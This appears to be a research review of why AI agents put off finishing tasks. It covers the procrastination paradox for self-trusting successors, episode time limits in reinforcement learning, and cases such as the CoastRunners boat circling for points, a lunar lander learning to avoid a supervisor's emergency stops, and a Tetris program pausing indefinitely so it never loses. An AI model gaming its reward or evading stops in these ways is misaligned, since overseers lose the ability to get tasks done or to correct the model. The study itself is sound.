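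Real machines don't run forever, so every real chain of agents has an end. That end helps only if the agents' reasoning takes it into account, and even then the delay may be very long. With a countdown from a million, the button can stay unpressed for a million steps. The paradox is a weak prediction about real machines because it assumes endless time, exact ties and complete trust. It is more useful as a test for theories of trust. A person sees at once that pressing the button is the only way to be sure it gets pressed, so a theory that permits waiting is incomplete.

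Delegation can also be restricted. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that delegation is harder to justify than a single action, because the first agent must vouch for every judgement the second might make. It suggests one possible solution, which is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only to prove theorems. The first agent then has to press the button itself, but it loses most of the benefit of having a successor.

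### Trust about "never", and discounting

An endless chain of true theories is possible if the trust covers only some statements. Fallenstein builds each Tₙ from PA and the axiom "if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". PA can check any particular n mechanically, and if ZFC is consistent, n will pass, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. PA can't prove that every n passes, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

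If Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and the world is computable, Tₙ₊₁'s proofs that something will never happen can be trusted. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that a machine will never destroy the world, but the machine does so at some step. Arithmetic can verify what happens at that step, so Tₙ₊₁ would also prove that the machine destroys the world, which would make it inconsistent. The argument doesn't carry over to proofs that an agent will eventually press the button, because if no agent ever does, no single step shows this. This matches the distinction between safety and liveness, since the chain supports endless trust that prohibitions will be obeyed but not that a required act will be performed.

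Discounted reward works like a prohibition here because both can be stated as claims about every finite stretch of time. Rewards after step t can't add up to more than the total weight still to come, so Fallenstein and Soares can restate a comparison of two discounted sums in this form. An agent with a discounted goal can then use Fallenstein's theories to justify an unlimited series of rewrites of itself.

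Discounting also breaks the tie between pressing now and handing over. If a press k steps from now is worth γᵏ, handing over is worth at most γ, which is less than the 1 for pressing now. A false belief that a later agent will press can't support itself either. If no agent ever presses, the value now is γᵏ times the value k steps later, for every k, so it must be 0. Any continuous utility function, meaning one in which sufficiently late actions make little difference, rules out such false beliefs.

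This fix changes the goal, because the operator didn't care when the press came and the new agent does. Under a continuous utility function, a civilisation that flourishes for long enough and then dies out is also almost as good as one that lasts forever, which many people would reject. A discounting agent may still postpone the press forever if it earns a little reward for each step it waits.

### A successor that might fail

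Suppose each handover has a small probability δ of ending the chain for good, perhaps because the machine breaks down. Handing over is then worth at most 1 − δ, so the agent presses at once. This works for any δ above zero, but it amounts to discounting with γ = 1 − δ. If δ is one in a million, a side benefit of more than a millionth for each step before the press makes the agent wait forever.

Handing over is worse than pressing only if the button is never pressed. If each successor presses at random with a probability of 10 per cent, one of them will eventually press it with probability 1, so handing over is again no worse than pressing.

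A proof-based agent would also have to doubt successors that it has proved reliable, which gives up the complete trust that the sequence of theories was meant to provide. It would do every job itself unless a successor's advantage outweighed δ.

### Trust without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it doesn't prefer to do so. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility trusts its later selves. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

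In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. It also avoids the paradox if it evaluates whole policies correctly, because "never press" is worth 0 and "press at step 5" is worth 1. But as Demski and colleagues point out, this agent doesn't trust a later self, because it has already made all the later decisions. Powerful agents can't realistically plan everything in advance.

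The other version makes one decision at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green button and a red button twice, and the second time it doesn't remember its first choice. Two green choices earn it $10, two red ones earn it $5, and one of each earns it nothing. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red this time too.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the agent in this version never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call the assumption rather strong. Another assumption is that each self-modification affects only one later decision.

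The conclusion still allows ties between options. If an agent gives every option in the button problem an expected value of 1, it has no reason to modify itself and can wait forever. Experience might not correct this. Demski and colleagues expect realistic versions of their theorems to keep some limit on self-modification, because an agent can't in finite time observe all the consequences of a change that affects infinitely many later decisions.

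*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts a limit of this kind and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon. In the button example, this would replace "eventually" with a deadline, provided the agents count from a fixed starting point. If each successor restarts the count, every agent can still leave the button to the next one.

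## Experiments on cutting training episodes short

The agents in the button problem have unlimited time, but training always stops at some point, usually after a fixed number of steps. The usual reference on how this affects learning is *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018). Control theorists had long known that the best action can depend on the time left, but Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning research had largely overlooked this, even in its popular benchmarks.

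### Two kinds of time limit

A time limit can be part of the task, like a deadline, or it can be used only in training, where frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. The two cases need different learning targets. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ at step t, receives reward r, and has a limit of T steps.

- **Real limit:** the target is r whenever the episode ends, including at the limit. Otherwise it is r + γV(s′, T − t − 1). The agent therefore has to observe the number of steps left, which Pardo and colleagues call time-awareness.
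- **Training limit:** the target is r only when the task itself is over. Otherwise, including at the limit, it is r + γV(s′). They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

A common mistake is to treat the time limit as a real ending when the agent can't observe how much time is left. The value target for the same state is then r if the episode is cut off at that step and r + γV(s′) otherwise, and the agent learns an average of the two. If each visit to a state has a 1/T chance of being the last step, where T is the limit, that average is r + γ(1 − 1/T)V(s′), so the limit acts like extra discounting. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 1,000 steps shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 91, and a limit of 50 shortens it to 34.

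The chance of reaching the limit also depends on what the agent does. The database agent, for example, earns 1 per step until it finishes a backup worth 50, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 50 steps. If it always finishes at once, it never reaches the limit, so waiting one step and then finishing appears to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If it starts waiting through whole episodes, one step in 50 is the last, and the same delay appears to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.98 × 50 = 49.5. Finishing at once is worth 50 in both cases, so whichever the agent does, the other looks better. Pardo and colleagues identify this dependence on the agent's behaviour as a source of unstable training.

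### Three small tasks

In the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives −1. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that sees the clock can learn this. An agent that doesn't see it has to treat every step in A alike, and for T of 3 or more it does best by never jumping. (For T = 2, jumping with probability one half at each step earns 0.25 on average.)

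The Two-Goal Gridworld has goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move gives −1, staying put gives 0, and an episode ends after three steps or at a goal. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents with Q-learning, starting each episode from a random cell.

| Agent | What it learned | When this is the right policy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the limit as an ending, sees no clock | Head for the closest goal, even one out of reach | Never |
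| Counts the limit as an ending, sees the clock | Head for the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put | The limit is real |
| Bootstraps at the limit | Head for the goal worth 50 | The limit exists only in training |

The agent without a clock goes wrong because it spreads the value of the goals to cells too far away to reach them in time. It correctly values a cell next to the larger goal at 49. For each additional step away, it multiplies the value by 2/3 × 0.99 and subtracts 1. It therefore values a cell four steps from the goal at about 12, although an agent that starts there runs out of time and loses about 3. This world is small enough for us to compute the correct values, so we can attribute the error to the learning target rather than to too little training or a weak network.

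In the Queue of Cars, the agent earns 1 for reaching an exit nine slots away. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time but has a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, an agent that always stays in the queue is certain to arrive, while one that always overtakes arrives only 35 per cent of the time. With only nine steps to cover the nine slots, always staying in the queue succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time and always overtaking 13 per cent. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for neural networks. When the agent could see how much time was left, it learned to switch between the two actions according to its position and the remaining time. When it couldn't, it settled on a worse mixture of the two, which varied with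 the random seed.

### Robots that leap and robots that stand still

Pardo and colleagues also gave PPO the remaining time as an extra input on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them with a limit of 1,000 steps. This significantly improved performance and stability. At γ = 0.99, agents without this input often did as well at first but then levelled off. As a robot gets better at staying upright, it reaches the time limit more often, and the targets it learns from conflict more. At γ = 1, training without the input often diverged.

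One of the robots, the one-legged hopper, earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Given a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This is the right policy for 300 steps, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

Without the clock and with γ = 1, the hopper instead learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. Discounting can't be why it seemed to put off its task, because rewards weren't discounted. The time limit is one possible cause of such behaviour, and the size of the bonus is another. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker with γ = 0.99 and varied only the bonus. With a bonus of 1 it walked, with 5 it balanced but never took a step, and with no bonus it fell forward.

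### Training short and running long

When the time limit exists only in training, an agent that bootstraps at the limit can learn enough from very short episodes. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopper on episodes of 200 steps, and it then kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped at the limit reached far more targets than the one that treated the limit as the end of the task.

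Bootstrapping doesn't help if the agent never learns what happens after the cut. In the earlier example with the auditor, the agent loses 1 if it makes a backup and 2 if it has none at step 100. If every training episode runs from step 0 to step 50, the agent never experiences the penalty at step 100, so never making a backup looks best.

If the code treats the cut as a real ending, the state "no backup at step 50" gets a value of 0. If the code bootstraps from that state instead, nothing corrects the state's estimated value, because no update starts there. In a table initialized to zero, the estimate therefore stays at 0. At γ = 0.99 the correct value is −0.61, because the best plan is still to make the backup at step 99.

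Starting some episodes at random later steps, with no backup made, would solve the problem. Those episodes reach the penalty, and bootstrapping carries its effect back to step 0. The agent also needs to see how much time is left until the audit. If its clock counted down to the training cut instead, it would learn that nothing matters after step 50.

Training episodes of 200 steps were enough for the hopper because hopping repeats. Its posture at step 10,000 resembles postures from training, so its estimates still apply. But nothing in the first 50 steps of the backup task resembles the audit. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states enough for the agent to explore.

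Reda and colleagues measured how badly a policy can perform from unfamiliar states. A walker trained from nearly identical starting poses scored 2,459 from those poses, but only 199 when its joints started anywhere in the middle half of their range. A walker trained on this wider range scored 1,793 on it. With varied starts, most of the robots learned more slowly and ended with lower scores from the poses they trained on.

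Another remedy is to let episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends them until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. By the paper's bound, 459 extra steps at γ = 0.99 keep the missing part of the return below 1 per cent of the largest possible return. The database agent would then reach the audit in every episode where it waited.

Removing restarts altogether can make learning harder. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots in one uninterrupted run and found that they usually did better when the simulation occasionally returned them to the start at random. In one run without restarts, a humanoid that was supposed to stand up spent a long time in a small range of low postures. It was exploring too little to find anything better, though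 an observer could think it was putting off the task.

### How much the mistake matters

Experimental evidence is mixed on how much the difference between termination and truncation matters, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare over 50 design choices. The discount factor strongly affected performance, but the treatment of time limits seemed to have no effect. They suggest that the limit of 1,000 steps was long enough to make the difference unimportant, which fits the small drop in effective horizon from 100 steps to 91. Their scores also covered only those 1,000 steps, so they could not show whether a robot would fall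 soon afterwards.

With the same limit of 1,000 steps, Reda and colleagues found significant improvements from bootstrapping, especially for two robots that often reach the limit. They used a different algorithm, TD3, which learns from a large store of past experience. Pardo and colleagues argue that such experience becomes outdated when time limits are mishandled, because the chance of reaching the limit changes as the agent learns. In a gridworld, they found that bootstrapping at the limit removed almost all the harm from storing a lot of experience. This could explain why the two robot studies disagree, though neither study tested this explanation.

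Researchers can isolate a cause in these experiments by rerunning the same task many times and changing only the treatment of the limit. The results don't show how often the mistake matters in larger systems, where it is harder to know which later states resemble familiar ones. Reda and colleagues warn that more realistic environments may give different results. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) does report a similar pattern, though, in a language-model agent that browses the web, which often stopped too early after training with a five-step limit.

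Time limits can also distort the test. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a short cut-off can make a problem too easy, because it frees an agent that would otherwise stay stuck. If the requirement has no deadline, the cut-off would hide the failure that the test should reveal.

### Two flags instead of one

Until version 0.26, the Gym library made this mistake easy because it reported the end of an episode with a single flag, "done", and put the reason in a side field that many programmers didn't know about. In July 2022 its maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a popular learning algorithm) and found that only one handled time limits correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

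Gym 0.26 and Gymnasium return two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers rejected designs that would have let old code run unchanged, because nothing would then have prompted programmers to fix it. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* corrects the learning code by replacing "done" with "terminated" in a single line. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

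The designer still has to flag a real deadline as what Gymnasium calls a termination. The library includes a wrapper (code placed around the environment) that adds the time to the agent's observations. But the standard time-limit wrapper reports a truncation, as Towers and colleagues explain. If a designer uses it for "back up by midnight on Friday", the agent learns as though it could still earn the reward on Saturday.

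### An ending can act as a penalty

A supervisor, as well as a time limit, can end an episode early. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. The agent starts from an existing policy, receives a reward of −1 for each stop, and learns to avoid stops while staying close to that policy. All the supervisors in the experiments were simulated.

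One test on a simulated lunar lander set the reward for a stop to 0, so the agent had no reason to change its policy. But when the code marked each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate at landing collapsed. The proposed remedy is to treat a stop as a truncation.

The stops mattered because the agent's objective still contained other terms, which favour staying close to the old policy and varying the actions. If these terms add 0.1 per step, continuing is worth about 10 at γ = 0.99. A stop loses all of that, which is ten times the usual penalty for a stop. In the exact version of the method, the terms cancel for an agent that copies the old policy, so it would lose nothing from a stop. The collapse therefore probably also depends on approximations in the practical algorithm.

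Wan and colleagues found a similar effect with falls. They penalised a simulated humanoid by 10 for each fall and then put it back on its feet. One version of the agent counted the rewards that came after a fall, and the other ignored them. With an algorithm called SAC, the version that counted later rewards fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while the other fell 1.4 times. The version that fell more also earned more reward per step, because its riskier movement gained more reward than the falls lost.

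Ending an episode early benefits an agent if the remaining rewards are negative and hurts it if they are positive. *DERAIL* (2020) uses this to test algorithms that learn a reward from demonstrations. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version, so a good score in only one version isn't evidence that the algorithm has learned the task.

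Handling endings correctly doesn't guarantee that the agent completes its task. Pronovost and colleagues also tested an earlier method that only teaches the agent to avoid stops, without keeping it close to the old policy. When the supervisor stopped the lander only for descending too fast near the ground, the agent learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground. It never landed, because nothing in its training rewarded landing.

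## Experiments and recorded cases of agents that put off finishing

Agents other than the lunar lander have failed to finish because they kept planning to start at the next step, left the work to others, or received more reward by continuing. Researchers have produced some of these failures in controlled experiments. Several of the best-known cases are single observations, and later papers have sometimes misreported them.

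### An agent that always planned to start at the next step

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to demonstrating procrastination directly. At each step, the agent can either collect 4 points or move along a route that gives 1,000 points on the sixth move and nothing before that. Collecting the 4 points sends the agent back to the start of the route. Over 200 steps, always following the route earns 33,000 points, compared with 792 for always collecting the small reward.

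The agent knows all this in advance, so it has nothing to learn. At each step, it uses a tree search to simulate many possible continuations, plans the next ten steps and carries out only the first.

In one series of runs, the agent discounted hyperbolically, weighting a reward n steps away by 1/(1 + κn)^β, with β = 1 and κ between 1 and 3. At κ = 1.8, its plan at every one of the 200 steps was to collect 4 points now and start the long route at the next step. It never started the route, and Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". With a constant discount factor γ, the agent never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. It always collected the small reward at γ = 0.4 and below, and always followed the long route at γ = 0.6 and above.

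Hyperbolic discounting can produce such plans, but the reported values of κ don't fit the printed formula. Lamont and colleagues report that the agent was short-sighted for κ up to 1.8 and far-sighted above that. A larger κ gives distant rewards less weight, so the order should be reversed. The formula also implies that the agent should have started immediately at every κ they tested. The table shows the discounted value of each choice, counting the current reward at full weight and omitting the few points that follow the 1,000.

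| κ (with β = 1) | Start the long route now | Collect 4 points, then start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166.7 | 146.9 |
| 1.8 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 20.4 |

Waiting is better only when κ is above about 8. A steeper formula with β = 2 would explain the plan at κ = 1.8, because starting now would be worth 10.0 and waiting one step would be worth 11.2. However, that formula would not explain why the agent became far-sighted at higher κ.

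In the other runs, too, the agents acted more short-sightedly than their discount formulas imply. At γ = 0.4 the route is worth 10.2 and six small rewards in a row are worth 6.6, yet the agent collected the small rewards. A third agent had a growing horizon of the kind Hutter considered, with a weight of t^−1.01 at step t. It ignored the route for about 100 steps, then followed it more and more often, and ended with 15,412 points. By the formula, the route was already the better choice at step 1, worth 164 against 144 for the small rewards, but Lamont and colleagues attribute the change in behavior to the growing horizon.

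The search may have undervalued the route, since a random continuation makes six correct moves in a row only once in 64 attempts. Or the program may have weighted rewards differently from the formula. In either case, the agent never carried out its own plan, but the experiment is weak evidence about which kind of discounting causes this.

### Leaving the work to others

An agent can also delay because another agent might do the work. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025) study "labour games", in which a group of agents has T steps to complete U units of work, where U is less than T. At each step, every agent either works or idles. An agent loses r for each unit it does, and loses a larger amount, f, if the work is unfinished at the end. Its labour capacity is f/r, the number of units at which its loss from working equals its loss from failing.

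An agent whose capacity is at least U would rather do the whole job than fail. If it knew that nobody would help, it wouldn't care when it worked, because each unit carries the same penalty r at every step and there is no discounting. Any chance of help gives it a reason to wait, because each unit that another agent does spares it that penalty. Waiting is safe as long as at least U steps remain, so the agent idles for T − U steps and then works without a break. If another agent does a unit, it can wait one step longer, so the last unit is always done on the last step.

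Suppose two such agents have 10 units to do in 14 steps. Both idle for four steps, and then each does one unit. In this theory, only an agent willing to finish the job starts, so each now knows it can count on the other. Together they can do the remaining eight units in four steps, so they idle for another five steps and work for the last four.

Schiavone and colleagues conclude that if a task had no deadline, agents would put it off forever. Even a lone agent, with no others to rely on, would do this, because agents lose f only at the deadline. The database agent was in a similar position, since making a backup only lost it reward.

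Tasks that need several agents fare worse. Suppose a job takes 10 units of work and two agents each have a capacity of 6. If they shared the work equally, each would lose only five sixths as much as it would from failure, so both would gain from cooperating. But neither would do all 10 units alone, and any work one agent does is wasted if the other doesn't join in, so neither ever starts, according to Schiavone and colleagues.

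This result depends on how pessimistic the agents are. If one unit of work is enough to find out whether the other agent will join, an agent that starts risks a sixth of f to gain the same amount, so starting is worthwhile when the chance of cooperation is above one half. An agent loses nothing by waiting to see whether others will do the work, so even a tiny chance of help justifies waiting.

In the experiments, four agents learned by PPO, each with its own network. The job took 10 to 12 units of work, and an agent working alone could have finished it two to four steps before the deadline. Failure reduced each agent's reward by 1. Two of the agents lost 1/12 for each unit of work they did, so either would have done the whole job alone. The other two lost 1/6 and 1/2 per unit. The discount factor was 1, so discounting can't explain any delay.

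After about 10,000 games, the two willing agents were each doing roughly half the work, and the other two did less than one unit per game on average. The group almost always completed the job, typically close to the deadline, though two agents working from the start could have finished with seven to ten steps to spare. These results, averaged over four runs, match the theory, but they don't show that the prospect of help caused the delay, because every version of the experiment had four agents. A lone agent with γ = 1 is indifferent to timing and might also work late.

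As a remedy, Schiavone and colleagues cut the cost of each agent's first unit of work by 90 per cent to make it easier to show willingness. The two reluctant agents then did about one unit each per game, but the group still tended to finish at the deadline. In another version, each agent could see the others' costs. This spread the losses more evenly, but the group failed more often. Schiavone and colleagues suspect that the game had become a contest over who would give in first.

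Neither change gives the agents a reason to finish early, but a penalty for each step the job is unfinished would. If an agent expects someone else to do the next unit with probability p, waiting one step saves it about p × r, so the penalty must be larger than that.

### Points that stop at the finish line

The most famous agent that didn't finish its task scored more by carrying on. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

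The score does not directly reward progress around the course, so changing the discount factor would give the agent no direct reason to cross the finish line. OpenAI suggested several fixes, including training on human demonstrations, adding human feedback and learning a reward from many similar games, but reported no test of them on the boat. The case is an observation from training, without a comparison in which only the reward changed, but the cause is clear because the rules of the game show where the points came from.

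In an older case, the designers added a bonus to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained an agent that could reach the goal.

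Later accounts of the CoastRunners boat have changed the details. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) says the boat circles around the goal, and *Examples of AI’s behaving badly* calls the circles tiny. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) says the boat scores by crashing into obstacles.

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a line of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the final move onto the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal except the final one, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and without discounting it can keep doing this forever.

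Discounting limits how much the agent can gain by putting off the goal. From the state next to the goal, finishing is worth 100, while moving back and forth forever is worth about 49 at γ = 0.99 and about 499 at γ = 0.999. The agent avoids the goal only if γ is above 0.995, so in this case a more far-sighted agent is less likely to finish.

The standard repair is from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus of

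γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. In Klassen's example, with γ = 1, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A move forward then earns a bonus of 3 and a move back loses 3, so a round trip again costs 2, as it did before the bonus.

The general proof uses the discounted sum of bonuses, in which every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the bonuses over an endless run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If an episode ends at step T in state s_T, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over. The designer should set the potential of final states to 0, because a positive value would favour early endings and a negative one would favour late endings.

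The repair only keeps the added bonus from changing which policy is best. If the best policy for the original reward is to procrastinate, it remains the best policy. The database agent that earned 1 per step until it finished a backup worth 50 would still never finish at γ = 0.99. The repair wouldn't help the CoastRunners boat either, because its original reward was the score.

Potential-based bonuses speed up learning by varying amounts. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, they made learning only marginally faster than ordinary shaping did. But the results depended much less on the size of the bonus, which made the reward easier to tune.

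Ng and colleagues also traced other known failures of reward shaping to bonuses without this form. In one, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. The cause is plausible, but the story is an anecdote, published on the basis of a personal communication from David Andre and Astro Teller to Stuart Russell.

### Imitation learners that avoid the end

A learned reward may also lead an agent to avoid finishing. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy demonstrations while a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the agent. The agent receives more reward when D is higher. A common choice of reward is −log(1 − D), which is positive for any D between 0 and 1. If completing the task ends the episode, the agent stops receiving this reward.

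Suppose the agent is one step from its goal and γ = 0.99. The discriminator assigns D = 0.9 to steps towards the goal and D = 0.1 to steps away from it, so these earn rewards of 2.30 and 0.11. Finishing at once is worth 2.30, stepping back once before finishing is worth 4.64, and stepping back and forth forever is worth about 120. As training continues, the discriminator may learn that the demonstrator never stepped back, which lowers the reward for stepping back towards zero but can't make it negative.

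Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues identified this bias in their 2018 paper *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They fixed D at 0.5 for every step, which removed all information about the demonstrations. A simulated hopper then earned a reward of 0.69 per step for as long as it stayed upright, and it still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score. On a task where long episodes are good, an agent can therefore score fairly well without learning to imitate anything.

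The same reward discourages finishing in tasks that an agent should complete quickly, such as reaching for a block with a robot arm. Some methods use log D instead, which is always negative and so favours ending the episode, even through failure. Kostrikov and colleagues represent the time after an episode as an extra state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. With D at 0.5 everywhere and γ = 0.99, finishing and carrying on both have a discounted return of about 69. This change let them use one algorithm for both kinds of task without adapting the reward to each.

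### The curious agent and the television

Some agents receive a bonus for curiosity, which encourages them to explore when other rewards are rare. One common version rewards the agent for observations it failed to predict. As the agent learns, familiar places become predictable and the bonus shrinks. But if a maze contains a television that switches channels at random, the screen stays unpredictable. The agent may then get the most reward by staying in front of it and never looking for the exit.

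In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) call this the "couch-potato" problem. The television is an illustration, but they saw similar behaviour in a simulated maze. An agent with the older bonus kept firing a tagging device at the walls, where the marks were hard to predict, instead of searching for its goal.

Their fix stores observations from the current episode in memory and gives a bonus only for a new observation that would take many steps to reach from every stored one. Each new channel is only one step from the last, so watching television soon brings no bonus. In navigation tasks in two 3D environments, agents with the new bonus did better than agents with the older one. The comparison was controlled, but it didn't measure how much of the difference was due to lingering. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* instead extends potential-based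 shaping to curiosity bonuses, so that they can't change which policy is best.

### The paused game of Tetris

In another often-told case, a program avoided a loss by waiting, though waiting earned it nothing. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII presented a program that plays Nintendo games. It uses a recording of a person playing to work out which values in the console's memory tend to rise, then searches for button presses that raise them. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

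*Examples of AI's behaving badly* summarises this as pausing the game to avoid ever losing. Pausing trivially satisfies the safety requirement "never lose". The case is a single demonstration, and Murphy reported no fix. Removing the pause button would have prevented the stalling, but the program would then have lost because no remaining move could save the game.

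## How the training of language-model agents limits their horizon

In most of the games and robot tasks discussed so far, the rules or a clock ended the episode. A language model usually ends the episode itself by declaring that it has finished. Its training affects when it does this, mainly through length limits and the demonstrations it copies. Discounting also has a measurable effect, but most language-model training doesn't use it.

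### Episodes that the model ends itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, each token is an action and the episode is one complete answer, which ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the maximum number of tokens. An agent that uses tools works in turns, each consisting of writing a command and reading the result. In the usual arrangement for such agents, as described in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the episode ends when the agent signals completion or reaches the turn limit. Tests then check the state of the environment, and the agent receives a single reward of 1 or 0.

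*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. The return then equals the final reward, however long the run. An agent earns 1 whether it solves a task at turn 3 or at turn 300. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the value at the start would be 0.90 for a solution at turn 3 and about two ten-millionths for one at turn 300.

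So the only time pressure comes from the limit, and it is very weak early in a run. Suppose each turn of work has a 10 per cent chance of finishing the job, and the limit is 50 turns. Wasting the first turn lowers an agent's chance of success by 0.06 of a percentage point, while wasting a turn when only ten are left lowers it by 3.9 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a turn wasted at any stage would take 5 per cent off the value of success.

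Training is unlikely to be affected by a difference of 0.06 points. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times, often eight. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A success at turn 3 gets the same advantage as a success at turn 49.

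Token limits can end a run before the turn limit does. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several apps. They limited each run to 50 turns and to between 28,672 and 32,768 tokens, depending on the model's size. If each turn takes 1,000 tokens, the run ends after about 30 turns.

### What the model learns from a run that reaches the limit

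In the robot experiments, the standard fix was to bootstrap at the time limit. Bootstrapping requires an estimate of future reward, which GRPO doesn't compute. The designer therefore has to decide what reward to give a run that was cut off, and this choice determines what the model learns about finishing.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one task. Two give a correct answer and two give a wrong one, with one early and one late in each pair. The other four are cut off at the limit. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The graded penalty is assumed to be 0.5 for late answers and 1 for attempts that are cut off.

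| Treatment of cut runs | Correct, early | Correct, late | Wrong, early | Wrong, late | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Graded length penalty | 1.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 | −0.13 | −0.63 |
| Left out of the update | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Fixed reward of −1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

If a run cut off at the limit gets a reward of 0, it counts the same as a wrong answer. Near the limit, the model does best to submit any answer that might be right. If it has no such answer, it gains nothing by stopping. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to shorten reasoning. It discards whatever is unfinished at the limit, gives it zero reward, and tightens the limit over several rounds of training. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to use half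 as many tokens, while its performance dropped by only 2 per cent.

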